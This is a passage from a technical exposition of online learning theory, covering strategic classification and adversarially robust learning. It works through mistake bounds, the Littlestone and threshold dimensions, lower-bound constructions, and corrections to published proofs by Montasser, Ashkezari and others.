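The star graph that Ahmadi, Blum and Yang use shows how badly this can go. It has six profiles, numbered 0 to 5. A person with profile 0 can switch to any of the other five, and a person with any other profile can switch only to profile 0. The hypothesis class contains five rules, r_1 to r_5, where r_i approves profile i and rejects everything else. Suppose r_3 is the correct rule. Then people with profiles 0 and 3 are deserving, because they can present profile 3, and everyone else is undeserving.

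The rules are singletons with Littlestone dimension 1, and ordinary halving would make at most two errors on them, but here it makes infinitely many. At most one rule approves each profile, so the majority vote rejects all six. A deserving person with profile 0 therefore has no reason to switch, presents profile 0, and is wrongly rejected. If the learner ignores the possibility of switching, it discards all five rules, including r_3, because none of them approves profile 0. If it allows for switching, it discards none, because every rule would have approved this person, and it makes the same error on the next person like them. An adversary who fixed the list of applicants before round 1 could cause the same errors, so the damage does not depend on choosing applicants adaptively.

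A better learner approves every profile that at least one remaining rule approves. It starts by approving profiles 1 to 5 and rejecting profile 0. It can err only by approving an undeserving person. If that person presents profile 1, for example, the error proves that r_1 is wrong. After at most four such errors, only r_3 is left.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than four. An adversary who knows the next classifier chooses the next person as follows.

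| The deployed classifier | The next person | The error | Rule that the error excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| approves profile 0 | undeserving, with some profile j from 1 to 5 | the classifier approves them, at profile 0 if it rejects profile j | r_j |
| rejects every profile | deserving, with profile 0 | the classifier rejects them | none |
| rejects profile 0 and approves some profile j | undeserving, with profile j | the classifier approves them at profile j | r_j |

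Each error excludes at most one rule, so after four errors at least one rule still fits everything the learner has seen. When the person has switched to profile 0, the learner is even worse off than the table suggests. It sees an undeserving person at profile 0 but can't tell which of the five profiles they started from, so it can't discard any rule.

### Bounds for any graph

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang turned the idea behind the better learner into a general algorithm. Let Δ be the largest number of other profiles that any person can switch to. Their algorithm approves a profile if at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules approve it, so a small minority is enough.

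When the learner wrongly approves someone at profile z, it discards every rule that approves z. These make up at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules still under consideration at that point. The right rule h* is not discarded, because it rejects every profile an undeserving person can reach.

Now suppose the learner wrongly rejects someone at z. This person would have switched if switching could have helped, so z is their true profile and the learner has rejected everything in N[z]. N[z] contains at most Δ + 1 profiles, and less than a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules approved each one. At least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules therefore approve none of them, and the learner discards those rules. The learner again keeps h*, because h* approves a profile that this deserving person can reach.

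Every error thus shrinks the set of rules by a factor of at most 1 − 1/(Δ + 2), which gives

number of errors ≤ (Δ + 2) ln |H|.

With 1,024 rules and Δ = 5, this bound is 48, whereas halving's is 10 when nobody's response depends on the classifier. The learner also needs to know the graph, since it uses N[z] to decide which rules to discard.

In *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024), Ahmadi and colleagues found the smallest number of errors that a deterministic learner can guarantee on any given class and graph. In their trees, each edge represents an error the learner can make. A node with profile x has one edge for wrongly rejecting a deserving person at x and, for each profile v in N[x], one edge for wrongly approving an undeserving person at v. For every path from the root to a leaf, H must contain a rule that could be right about all the errors on the path. After a wrong rejection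 at x, the rule must approve some profile in N[x]. After a wrong approval at v, it is enough that someone who could have presented v can reach no profile that the rule approves.

That last condition lets the adversary induce the errors first and choose the true profiles at the end, to fit whichever rule remains. The Strategic Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree, and it equals the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can achieve.

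In the star example, a deepest tree has profile 0 at every internal node. Of the seven edges leaving each node, the two for errors at profile 0 exclude no rule, and the other five exclude one rule each. At least one rule therefore remains on every path after four levels, so the dimension is at least 4. The better learner above shows that it is also at most 4.

The matching algorithm approves a profile exactly when a wrong approval there would lower the dimension of the version space, so every wrong approval lowers it. Every wrong rejection lowers it too. If a wrong rejection at x left the dimension at d, the edge for this error and the edges for wrong approvals throughout N[x] would all lead to trees of depth d. Joining these trees under x would give a tree of depth d + 1, which contradicts the definition of d.

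More freedom to switch does not always mean more errors. If everyone can present every profile, any classifier in effect either approves everybody or rejects everybody. The learner rejects everybody until its first error and approves everybody after that, so the dimension is 1 even though Δ may be infinite.

### Should the learner reveal its draw?

A randomised learner gains from hiding its random choice against ordinary attacks, but in strategic classification it can gain from revealing it. Suppose the learner in the star example picks one of the five rules at random and hides its choice. A deserving person with profile 0 can only guess which profile to present, and the learner wrongly rejects them four times out of five. If the learner reveals the rule before the person responds, the person switches to the right profile and the learner approves them every time.

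The adversary still has to choose the next person before the learner draws. It can send an undeserving person with profile 1, but the learner errs only if it draws r_1, and it can discard r_1 afterwards either way. Ahmadi and colleagues' 2024 analysis bounds the expected errors by 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.28, whereas an adversary can force a deterministic learner into four. With 1,025 outer profiles instead of five, the bound rises to about 6.5 expected errors, compared with 1,024 errors for a deterministic learner. If people see only the probabilities, the adversary in Ahmadi and colleagues' 2023 paper can make the learner err with probability at least one half in each of the first 1,024 rounds, for a total of at least 512 expected errors.

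The star is an unusually favourable case. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) proved the first lower bound for randomised learners in the realizable setting. The proof uses a graph in which each profile u_i can switch to every profile p_j except p_i, and rule i approves only p_i. The adversary picks a secret index s and keeps sending an undeserving person with profile u_s. Only rule s rejects this person. If the learner deploys any other rule i, the person switches to p_i, and the learner finds out only that i is not s. So a learner that must deploy rules from H has to try them one at a time. With n rules and T rounds, it makes at least min{T/2, n/4} errors on average.

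A learner that may use other classifiers has a way to find out more. It can approve every profile, so that nobody has any reason to switch and u_s shows itself. Hutton and colleagues therefore add a few profiles from which the adversary can punish such classifiers whenever the learner uses them with more than a small probability. For Littlestone dimension d, they obtain a lower bound of order

min{√(Td), dΔ}

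on the worst graphs. Once T exceeds dΔ², randomising can no longer beat the order dΔ that deterministic learners already face there.

For shorter runs it can help. When H has n rules, Hutton and colleagues' learner approves everybody with a small probability p, and otherwise deploys a random rule from those that remain. It uses the rounds in which it approves everybody to discard every rule that would have erred. The expected number of errors is at most

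pT + ((1 − p)/p) ln n.

The first term covers errors from approving everybody, and the second covers errors made by the random rules. With 1,024 rules and 10,000 rounds, the best choice of p is about 0.026 and the bound is about 520 errors, whereas trying the rules one by one could lead to 1,023. But the bound grows with the square root of T, so on its own it does not limit the total number of errors over an endless run. If the run is long enough, the learner does better by switching to a deterministic method.

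Institutions often keep their classifiers secret, hoping to prevent manipulation. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who can't see the current classifier and instead respond to a weighted average of past ones. A classifier used k rounds before the most recent one has weight proportional to γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1. For example, an applicant with γ near 0 responds almost entirely to last year's admission rule, while one with γ near 1 weighs all past years almost equally.

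In this model, keeping the classifier secret can cause the learner to make more mistakes. When people know the classifier and switch profiles only if it helps, a rejected person must have presented their true profile, and the general algorithm above relies on this. A person who is guessing may switch to a profile that the learner then rejects, so a rejection no longer reveals their true profile. Shao and colleagues isolate this effect by letting people see the classifier but switch even when it doesn't help. On some graphs, this alone multiplies the best deterministic mistake bound by a factor of order k_in, the largest number of profiles from which people can reach any single profile.

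Outdated information can further increase the number of errors, in some cases causing a deterministic learner to make on the order of 1/(1 − γ) times as many as it would if it published its classifier (about ten times as many for γ = 0.9). The mistake bound for the learner that Shao and colleagues propose is still finite, but it contains both factors, k_in and 1/(1 − γ). These results assume that people keep trying to game a classifier they cannot see. If secrecy made them give up and present their true profiles, the problem would reduce to ordinary online learning, and the Littlestone dimension of the rules' effective decisions would again bound the number of errors.

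## Can any learner guarantee fewer successful attacks?

The SOA suffers at most lit(H) successful attacks. An attacker has less freedom than the adversary used to prove that lit(H) is the best possible mistake bound, and the learner may also have plenty of clean data. A better learner might use both facts to lower the bound to something like the VC dimension, which is only 1 for thresholds.

Montasser and colleagues argue that no learner can guarantee fewer successful attacks. Their Theorem 9 gives a lower bound for every hypothesis class, but for many classes this bound is far below lit(H).

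### The threshold dimension

Theorem 9 measures a class by the number of thresholds inside it. H contains k thresholds if there are inputs x_1, …, x_k and predictors h_1, …, h_k in H such that

h_i(x_j) = +1 exactly when j ≤ i.

The threshold dimension Tdim(H) is the largest such k, which is 1,024 for the running example. The inputs don't have to lie on a line, and H may contain many other predictors. For example, the class of all labellings of 1,000 inputs has threshold dimension 1,000, because for any ordering of the inputs it includes the labellings that are positive up to some input and negative after it.

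The link with the Littlestone dimension comes from model theory, a branch of mathematical logic. Saharon Shelah's work there implies that Tdim(H) is finite exactly when lit(H) is, and *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) restated his result for learning theory. Hatami and Lalov (2026), in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*, give the inequalities as

⌊log₂ lit(H)⌋ ≤ Tdim(H) ≤ 2^(lit(H)+1) − 1,

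for any class of positive finite Littlestone dimension, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The second inequality holds because a learner's adversary can split k thresholds in half ⌊log₂ k⌋ times, so lit(H) is at least ⌊log₂ k⌋. Montasser and colleagues print the upper limit as 2^lit(H), which is slightly too small. Three thresholds have Tdim 3, but their Littlestone dimension is only 1, because a tree of depth 2 needs four predictors. The slip does no harm, since their lower bound uses only the first inequality.

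### What the theorem claims

Theorem 9 has its quantifiers in a particular order. For every class H there is a distribution D such that, for every learner, there are a perturbation set U that keeps the data realizable and an attacker who makes at least

½ log₂(Tdim(H) − 1)

successful attacks.

D is chosen before the learner, so the bound applies even if the learner knows D perfectly. U must be chosen after the learner, because for any single U with a robustly correct h*, a learner that happens to deploy h* from the start suffers no successful attacks. The bad perturbation set may therefore differ between learners.

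For the 1,024 thresholds the formula gives ½ log₂ 1,023, or about 4.9993. Attacks come in whole numbers, so at least five are unavoidable, while halving guarantees at most ten. For a billion thresholds the theorem gives 15 and halving gives 29. The VC dimension is 1 in both cases, so no formula that uses only the VC dimension can cap the number of successful attacks. (A finite VC dimension is enough for some guarantees about classifiers trained before release, and for some learners that may decline to answer.)

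If lit(H) is infinite, so is Tdim(H), and for every number n, some distribution forces more than n successful attacks. Together with Theorem 8, this means that a class has a finite attack bound that holds for all distributions exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

### The construction

The construction makes the clean data completely uninformative about the perturbation set. For the 1,024 thresholds, D produces either point 1 with a positive label or point 1,024 with a negative label, each with probability one half. The perturbation set depends on a hidden threshold h_i, where i is any number from 1 to 1,023. The attacker can turn point 1 into any point that h_i labels positive, and point 1,024 into any point that h_i labels negative.

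| Hidden threshold | Point 1 can become | Point 1,024 can become | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 1 | 2 to 1,024 | 1 positive, 1,024 negative |
| h_600 | 1 to 600 | 601 to 1,024 | 1 positive, 1,024 negative |
| h_1023 | 1 to 1,023 | 1,024 | 1 positive, 1,024 negative |

The hidden threshold is robustly correct, so the data is realizable. Every other threshold mislabels some point the attacker can reach and has a robust risk of at least one half, so the learner has to find the hidden threshold exactly. Clean data, in any amount, rules out only h_1024, so the learner has to get all other information about i from the altered inputs.

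The attacker also tries to reveal little. When the clean input is 1, it presents the lowest reachable point that the deployed predictor labels negative. When the clean input is 1,024, it presents the highest reachable point that the predictor labels positive. For example, if the learner deploys h_512 and the clean input is 1, the attacker presents 513 whenever it can. The learner can then infer only that i is at least 513, so i could still be anything from 513 to 1,023. Presenting point i would also have fooled the predictor, but it would have ruled out every threshold below h_i.

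### Checking the proof

Montasser and colleagues first prove a version of the bound for a learner with a perfect attack oracle. Given a predictor and a labelled input, the oracle returns an allowed alteration that the predictor mislabels, whenever one exists. On the distribution above, the learner needs at least ½ log₂(Tdim(H) − 1) oracle queries to find a robustly correct predictor (Theorem 5).

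In the proof, they choose the hidden threshold at random and argue that each query leaves, on average, at least a quarter of the remaining possible thresholds. Starting from 1,023 thresholds, an average of at least 1,023/4^T therefore remain after T queries. They set T to ½ log₂ 1,023, which makes this lower bound equal to 1, and conclude that the learner has not finished.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the hidden threshold itself always remains a candidate. The average has to be greater than 1 to show that the learner hasn't always identified the threshold. The argument is easy to fix for 1,024 thresholds, because the average after four queries is at least 1,023/256, which is almost 4. The learner therefore needs a fifth query for some hidden thresholds.

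In fact it needs ten queries. Each of the oracle's answers only compares i with one number, so nine queries can produce at most 2⁹ = 512 different series of answers, too few to tell 1,023 thresholds apart. Ten queries are enough with binary search.

The step from queries to successful attacks has a more serious problem. According to the proof of Theorem 9, a learner with an oracle makes ½ log₂(Tdim(H) − 1) mistakes before it finds the hidden threshold, and random clean inputs can only make the learner's task harder. But Theorem 5 counts queries, and when the oracle reports that no harmful alteration exists, the learner has used a query and gained information without suffering a successful attack.

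A learner that chooses its own queries can exploit this by asking about point 1 with the predictor h_1022, then h_1021, then h_1020, and so on. The oracle finds no harmful alteration until the learner reaches the threshold just below the hidden one, at which point the oracle returns point i. The learner may need 1,022 queries, but at most one is a successful attack.

This trick fails in the attack protocol, where the learner doesn't choose the clean inputs. If the learner deploys h_1022 and the clean input is 1,024, the attacker can usually present point 1,022 and succeed. So the theorem's claim about attacks is plausible, but it needs a different argument.

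### How large is the remaining gap?

If Theorem 9 is correct as stated, the upper and lower bounds for thresholds differ by a factor of about two. The gap is much larger for a general class, where the only guarantee is that Tdim(H) is at least ⌊log₂ lit(H)⌋, so the lower bound is of order log log lit(H). For example, if lit(H) is a million, then Tdim(H) is at least 19 and the theorem guarantees at least ½ log₂ 18 successful attacks, which rounds up to three, while the SOA's upper bound is a million.

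In their introduction, Montasser and colleagues call this a possible exponential gap, but the gap between log log lit(H) and lit(H) is doubly exponential. They ask whether on the order of lit(H) successful attacks are unavoidable for every class, or whether some other quantity determines the right answer. Montasser restated both bounds in 2023 and still described the gap as open.

A better inequality between Tdim(H) and lit(H) could not close this gap. For the class of all labellings of 1,000 inputs, both dimensions are 1,000, but Theorem 9 still gives a lower bound of only five. That is too low for this class. Suppose D produces either input 1 with a negative label or input 2 with a positive label. Even exact knowledge of D gives a learner no information about the other 998 labels. Suppose the learner starts by labelling all 998 inputs negative and corrects a label only after an error. If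 all 998 are really positive, the attacker can present a new one each time the clean input is 2, and will succeed 998 times.

### A lower bound of order lit(H)

The same idea works for every class if the construction uses a Littlestone tree instead of thresholds. The argument below does not come from the 2021 paper or any other refereed source, so it deserves more suspicion than a published theorem, but it is short enough to check line by line.

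Let d = lit(H) be at least 3, and take a Littlestone tree for H of depth d.

1. Call the input at the root a. Follow the −1 edge to the next node, call its input b, and follow the +1 edge from there. Below that edge is a tree of depth d − 2, and every predictor that fits a path through it labels a negative and b positive.
2. Let D produce (a, −1) or (b, +1), each with probability one half. The learner may know this.
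3. Choose a path through the remaining tree by fair coin tosses, and let h* be a predictor in H that fits it. Let U(a) contain every input that h* labels negative and U(b) every input that h* labels positive. Then h* is robustly correct on the data.
4. The attacker spends one round on each node of the path. If the clean label equals h*'s label for the node, the attacker presents the node's input. Otherwise it leaves the clean input unaltered and moves on to the next node.

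Before each of these rounds, the learner has no information about h*'s label for the current node, because a fresh coin toss decides it. The deployed predictor is therefore wrong there with probability one half. The clean label is a second, independent coin toss, and it allows the attacker to present the node with probability one half. So the attack succeeds with probability at least one quarter in each of the d − 2 rounds, whatever happened earlier. This gives

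expected number of successful attacks ≥ (lit(H) − 2)/4.

The figure is an average over the possible paths, so at least one path matches or exceeds it, and that path's perturbation set is bad for this learner. The attacker never looks at the deployed predictor, so keeping it secret doesn't help the learner.

The lower bound is stronger still for guarantees that must hold in every run. All d − 2 attacks succeed with probability at least 1/4^(d−2), which is tiny for large d but not zero, so no learner can guarantee fewer than lit(H) − 2 successful attacks. The SOA never allows more than lit(H), so the upper and lower bounds differ by at most two.

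Against some learners, the attacker achieves all d − 2 successes with probability 1. Suppose the learner runs halving or the SOA, starts from the clean labels of a and b, and updates only after errors. Unaltered inputs then never change the deployed predictor, so the attacker can wait at each node for a suitable clean input. The attacker can also work out in advance which path contradicts the learner at every node.

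Other learners, if they know the attacker's method, can infer from an unaltered input that the clean label didn't match the node's. An attacker can avoid revealing this by acting only in a small, randomly chosen fraction of rounds and staying at each node until it has presented that node. An unaltered input then reveals almost nothing, and the expected number of successes approaches (lit(H) − 2)/2.

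For the 1,024 thresholds, the end points 1 and 1,024 can serve as b and a. They rule out only h_1024, and the remaining 1,023 thresholds have a tree of depth 9, so no learner can guarantee fewer than nine successful attacks on this distribution. A learner who runs halving on those 1,023 thresholds suffers at most ⌊log₂ 1,023⌋ = 9, so nine is the best possible guarantee. Theorem 9's figure of five is therefore correct, despite the problem with its proof.

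### Can clean data help other classes?

Montasser and colleagues also ask whether extra clean data reduces the number of successful attacks for some classes. It can on a favourable distribution. If D produces point 600 with a positive label and point 601 with a negative one, and the attacker may leave inputs unaltered, two clean examples identify h_600 and the learner never errs again. But a cap for all distributions must cover the two-point distribution in the tree argument, where the learner learns nothing more from D once it has seen both points. If that argument is right, clean data can lower the worst-case cap by at most two for any class.

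*Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) describes a game in which inputs come independently from an unknown distribution and an adversary controls the labels. In each round, the learner picks a predictor, the adversary picks a function that labels every possible input, and then the input arrives. The measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor in H.

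A class is learnable in this game if its VC dimension is finite. For a class of VC dimension d, Lazaric and Munos obtained regret of order √(dT log T) over T rounds in 2009. Thresholds on the real line are therefore learnable here, although a fully adversarial opponent can make a learner err on them forever. Lazaric and Munos's method is typically impractical because its time and memory grow in proportion to the size of the class. A faster algorithm from 2024 had a regret bound of order √d · T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Okoroafor and colleagues achieve order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with a practical number of calls to an optimisation routine, provided that the adversary's labelling functions come from a fixed class that is not too rich.

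These results don't carry over directly to the attack protocol, even though its clean inputs are also random, because the learner has to classify z_t, which the attacker picks after seeing both x_t and h_t. In the threshold construction, the clean inputs are always 1 or 1,024, while the errors occur at points such as 513 and 769, which D never produces. In hybrid learning, the inputs are random and an adversary chooses the labels, whereas here the attacker chooses the inputs to be classified and the labels all agree with h*.

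The hybrid results would be relevant if the attacker followed a fixed rule that did not depend on the deployed predictor, such as picking a random member of U(x_t). The altered inputs would then be independent draws from a single distribution, and a finite VC dimension would again be enough for a low error rate.

A low error rate does not guarantee a limit on the total number of successful attacks, and a regret bound that grows with √T allows that total to rise forever. When the learner is estimating a threshold between 0 and 1, errors can keep accumulating even if nobody alters the data. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the learner always deploys the midpoint between the highest known positive and the lowest known negative. After t examples, its chance of an error is about 1/(2t) on average, so the expected number of errors after T rounds is about ½ ln T, which is only about seven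 after a million rounds but grows without limit.

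## How much does it help to know which perturbations are allowed?

The constructions that force about lit(H) successful attacks are hard only because the learner doesn't know U. Suppose again that D produces only point 1 with a positive label and point 1,024 with a negative one. A learner who knows that 1 can become anything up to 600 and 1,024 can become anything from 601 up can deploy h_600 in round 1 and never make a mistake. Without that knowledge, no learner can guarantee fewer than nine successful attacks.

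That example is unusually easy for the learner because the clean data never varies. Ashkezari found the exact number of errors that a learner who knows U cannot avoid when an attacker also chooses the clean data. Each round has three steps.

1. The attacker presents z_t.
2. The learner, who knows U, predicts a label.
3. The attacker reveals a clean input x_t for which U(x_t) contains z_t, together with the true label y_t.

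The attacker may wait for the prediction before choosing x_t and y_t. The data must stay realizable, so after every round some predictor in H must be robustly correct on all the clean pairs revealed so far.

The learner can learn much more from seeing both the clean input x_t and the perturbed input z_t than from seeing z_t alone. If it finds out only that 513 is positive, it can discard the predictors that label 513 negative. If it also finds out that the clean input was 503, and it knows that 503 can be changed to any integer from 493 to 513, it can discard every predictor that labels any of those 21 points negative.

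### Choosing between two explanations

In step 2, z_t could have come from many clean inputs, some positive and some negative, and the learner can't tell which. Ashkezari starts with a simpler game, called the orientation game, that has only two possibilities. In each round the attacker shows the learner two clean inputs, x⁻ and x⁺, whose perturbation sets overlap. The learner guesses whether the true pair is x⁻ with a negative label or x⁺ with a positive one, and the attacker then reveals the answer. The sets have to overlap because otherwise the learner could tell which of the two inputs an altered input came from. The inputs x⁻ and x⁺ may be the same.

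A tree for this game has such a pair at every internal node. The −1 edge means the true input is x⁻, with a negative label, and the +1 edge means the true input is x⁺, with a positive label. For every path from the root to a leaf, H must contain a predictor that is robustly correct on all the true inputs along the path. The dimension L_U(H) is the depth of the deepest such tree, or infinity if there are trees of every depth. When U(x) contains only x, the two inputs at a node must be equal, and L_U(H) is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

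An attacker can force L_U(H) errors by walking down a tree of maximum depth. At each node, it presents a point in both U(x⁻) and U(x⁺), waits for the prediction, and reveals whichever of x⁻ and x⁺ has the opposite label.

To show that L_U(H) errors are also enough, Ashkezari first adapts the SOA to the orientation game. Let V⁺ contain the remaining predictors that are robustly correct on x⁺ with a positive label, and V⁻ those that are robustly correct on x⁻ with a negative label. No predictor belongs to both, since it would have to give two labels to a point in the overlap, but many may belong to neither. The learner picks the side with the larger L_U. Each error then lowers the dimension of the version space by at least 1, for the same reason as in the ordinary SOA.

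In the full game the learner sees only z_t, so it lists candidates for the original input. A negative candidate is an input x that can be perturbed into z_t and that some remaining predictor robustly labels negative. A positive candidate is the same, except that the predictor robustly labels it positive. The learner runs the orientation algorithm on every pair of a negative and a positive candidate. If some negative candidate wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts negative. Otherwise it predicts positive.

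Suppose this prediction is wrong. If the true label is negative, then x_t was on the negative list and lost at least one comparison. If the true label is positive, then some negative candidate beat every positive one, including x_t. Either way, the orientation algorithm got a comparison wrong. The learner gives it only that comparison from the round, with the correct answer. The orientation algorithm has therefore erred on every comparison it has received, which can happen at most L_U(H) times. So L_U(H) is exactly the best mistake bound in this setting.

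Ashkezari proves the same result for any number of labels, even infinitely many, using trees whose nodes each have two inputs and two different labels. The dimension also controls regret when the data is not realizable.

### From infinity to one, or from ten to nine

L_U(H) is at most lit(H), because a deepest tree of pairs can be turned into an ordinary Littlestone tree of the same depth. To do this, we replace each pair with a single point from the overlap of its perturbation sets. On every path, the matching predictor gives the right label to all altered versions of the true input, including the chosen point.

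How far below lit(H) it falls depends on how H and U fit together. The values below follow from the definitions.

| Hypothesis class | What an input can become | lit(H) | L_U(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all functions on an infinite set | any other input | infinite | 1 |
| all labellings of 1,000 inputs in 100 groups of ten | any input in its group | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,024 thresholds | any point within 10 places | 10 | 9 |
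| thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 | any point within 0.01 | infinite | infinite |

In the first row, a predictor that is robustly correct on any one input must give every input the same label. The first revealed label shows which of the two constant predictors is right, so a learner who knows U errs at most once. A learner who doesn't know U and corrects one input at a time can err forever, because the attacker can present a new input in every round. In the second row, the same argument applies within each group, so a learner who knows U errs at most once per group.

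Knowing U barely helps the learner with thresholds. Suppose the attacker can move inputs by up to 10 places and presents 513. If the learner predicts negative, the attacker reveals that the clean input was 503, with a positive label. Since 503 can become anything up to 513, the threshold must be at least h_513. If the learner predicts positive, the attacker reveals that the clean input was 523, with a negative label, so the threshold must be at most h_512. In both cases, the learner gets the same information as it would from the label of 513.

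The attacker loses a little only at the ends of the line, where it has no clean inputs on the far side. It can't use the differences among h_1 to h_10, or among h_1014 to h_1024, which leaves 1,005 thresholds or groups of thresholds to tell apart. A tree for them has depth ⌊log₂ 1,005⌋ = 9, and the depth is the same for every radius from 1 to 256. On the interval from 0 to 1, the dimension stays infinite for every radius below one half.

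Knowing U helps when it lets a clean example determine labels that H alone would not. If H is the class of all functions, the label of x determines no other labels, so every other label in U(x) is new information. If H is the class of thresholds, a positive label at 513 already implies a positive label at every point below it, so knowing U adds nothing about those points.

Ashkezari leaves open whether the learner can bound the number of successful attacks without seeing x_t. If lit(H) is finite, the learner can do this by running the ordinary SOA. The question is hard when lit(H) is infinite but L_U(H) is finite.

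### A short list of candidates

Developers rarely know U exactly, but may be able to list some possibilities. Ashkezari considers a learner who knows a finite family G that contains the true perturbation set U*. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm above for each U in G, with each copy assuming its U is the true one, and treats the copies as experts whose predictions it can combine. The copy that assumes U* errs at most L_{U*}(H) times, but the others may err any number of times.

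Theorem 16 combines them at random. Each expert has a weight, which falls when the expert errs, and the learner follows an expert drawn with probability proportional to its weight. If L* is the largest L_U(H) in the family, the expected number of errors is at most

L* + O(√(L* log |G|) + log |G|).

This holds only if the attacker chooses the label without knowing what the learner drew. The bound is also useless if any candidate in G has infinite dimension, even when the true one has a small dimension.

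Theorem 17 avoids that problem with a deterministic learner that works in phases. A phase starts with all the experts and predicts by majority vote. After every round the learner removes the experts that erred, and when none are left it starts a new phase with all of them. The printed bound is

(L_{U*}(H) + 1) log₂ |G|.

For 16 candidates and dimension 5, this is 24. But the proof counts only log₂ |G| errors per phase, which is one too few. Four errors can reduce 16 experts to 8, 4, 2 and 1, and removing the last one takes a fifth. The expert for U* errs at least once in each completed phase, so there are at most five completed phases with five errors each. It survives the final phase, so that phase has at most four errors. The total is 5 × 5 + 4 = 29.

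In general the argument gives a bound of L(⌊log₂ |G|⌋ + 1) + ⌊log₂ |G|⌋ errors, where L is L_{U*}(H). The printed formula can't be right, because with a single candidate its bound is zero errors. A learner with one candidate knows U, but an attacker can still force L errors, which matches the corrected formula.

A better bound is available from Weighted Majority, an older method that Montasser and colleagues use for a different purpose. Suppose the learner follows the weighted vote of the experts and halves an expert's weight whenever it errs. When the learner errs, experts with at least half the total weight have erred, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After M errors it is at most |G|(3/4)^M. The expert for U* still has a weight of at least 1/2^L. Comparing the two gives

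M ≤ (L + log₂ |G|) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (L + log₂ |G|).

For 16 candidates and dimension L = 5, the weighted bound is at most 21 errors. The gap between the two bounds grows quickly because the phase bound multiplies L by the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the weighted bound adds them. With L = 100 and 1,024 candidates, the corrected phase bound is 1,110 errors and the weighted bound is 265. Neither bound requires the other candidates to have finite dimension.

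Whether a list of candidates is worth using depends on lit(H). Suppose H contains all labellings of 1,000 inputs, and each of 16 candidates sorts the inputs into five groups within which the attacker can exchange them freely. Every candidate then has dimension 5, and the list cuts the guarantee from 1,000 errors to 21. If instead H is the 1,024 thresholds and the candidates are 16 different radii between 1 and 256, each candidate has dimension 9. The weighted bound is then 31 errors, while a learner who ignores the list and runs halving makes at most ten.

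### Families ordered by strength

A finite list can't express the most natural kind of uncertainty, where the learner doesn't know how far the attacker can move an input. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, allow infinite families of perturbation sets. Their learner receives random clean examples and outputs one fixed predictor. It succeeds if the predictor's robust risk is probably within ε of the best in H. This criterion limits an error rate, not the number of successful attacks, but the results show which kinds of partial knowledge can take the place of a finite Littlestone dimension.

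That matters because a finite Littlestone dimension is a strong requirement. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) calls the classes that meet it "somewhat contrived", since even thresholds on an interval do not.

Lechner and colleagues compare perturbation sets by strength. U₂ is at least as strong as U₁, with respect to H, if every predictor in H that withstands U₂ on an input also withstands U₁ on that input. A family is totally ordered if any two of its members are comparable. For example, balls of unknown radius form a totally ordered family, because a larger ball contains a smaller one.

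If the family is totally ordered and the data is realizable, the learner can look for the strongest perturbation set U in the family that some predictor in H withstands on the whole sample. The true set can't be stronger than this, so a predictor that withstands the strongest set also withstands the true set. Suppose D produces 100 with a positive label and 900 with a negative one, and the attacker can move both by at most r places. Some threshold is robustly correct for every r up to 399, but no larger. The learner deploys h_500, which withstands a radius of 399, so no attack can succeed even though the learner never finds out r.

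In general, one such predictor is not enough to guarantee a low risk on future inputs, so Lechner and colleagues combine several by majority vote. For VC dimension d their Theorem 1 needs a number of clean examples of order

d · 2^d · log(1/δ)/ε,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The Littlestone dimension does not appear. The price is the factor 2^d, which is harmless for thresholds but makes the product d · 2^d exceed 30 billion for a class of VC dimension 30. The search for the strongest U can also be slow, although a finite ordered family allows a binary search over its members.

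Realizability is essential when the learner has only clean examples. Lechner and colleagues show this with three inputs and two possible perturbation sets. The first input is positive and occurs a quarter of the time, the second never occurs, and the third is negative and occurs three quarters of the time. The clean data is the same under both perturbation sets. Under the weaker set, only the first input can become the second, so a learner should label the second positive and can reach zero risk. Under the stronger set, the third input can also become the second, so labeling the second positive gives a risk of 3/4, while labeling it negative gives a risk of 1/4.

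A perfect attack oracle removes this obstacle. For each subset of its sample, the learner finds the strongest perturbation set U that some predictor withstands. It can then ask the oracle whether that predictor also withstands the true attacker on that subset. The answer shows whether the true perturbation set is stronger than U. Because the family is ordered, the learner can run a binary search over all subsets of a sample of m examples, using on the order of m² queries.

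### Why the lower bound still stands

Montasser and colleagues showed that, even with a perfect attack oracle, learning requires a finite Littlestone dimension when the perturbation set U could be anything. Lechner and colleagues need only a finite VC dimension. The two results are consistent because the perturbation sets in Montasser and colleagues' lower bound are not ordered.

None of the 1,023 perturbation sets in that construction is stronger than any other, so a learner can't protect itself by preparing for the worst one. For example, point 1 has a longer reach when the hidden threshold is h_600 than when it is h_300, while point 1,024 has a shorter one. The predictor h_500 withstands the h_300 set on input 1 but not on input 1,024, and it withstands the h_600 set on input 1,024 but not on input 1.

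Lechner and colleagues also cover families made up of k ordered parts, such as balls under four different measures of distance. For these families, clean examples alone are no longer enough. Suppose the attacker can move points in one half of the line twice as far as points in the other, and clean examples don't show which half. If the lower half moves further, by up to 500 places while the upper half moves by up to 250, then 100 can become 600 and 900 can become 650, so the robustly correct thresholds are h_600 to h_649. If the upper half moves further, they are h_350 to h_399.

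With a perfect attack oracle, the learner can prepare one predictor for each part and use the oracle to choose among them. At least one of these predictors has low robust risk. A set of k predictors has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ k, whatever the dimension of H, so Montasser and colleagues' method for classes of finite Littlestone dimension applies to this set. The number of queries grows with (log k)².

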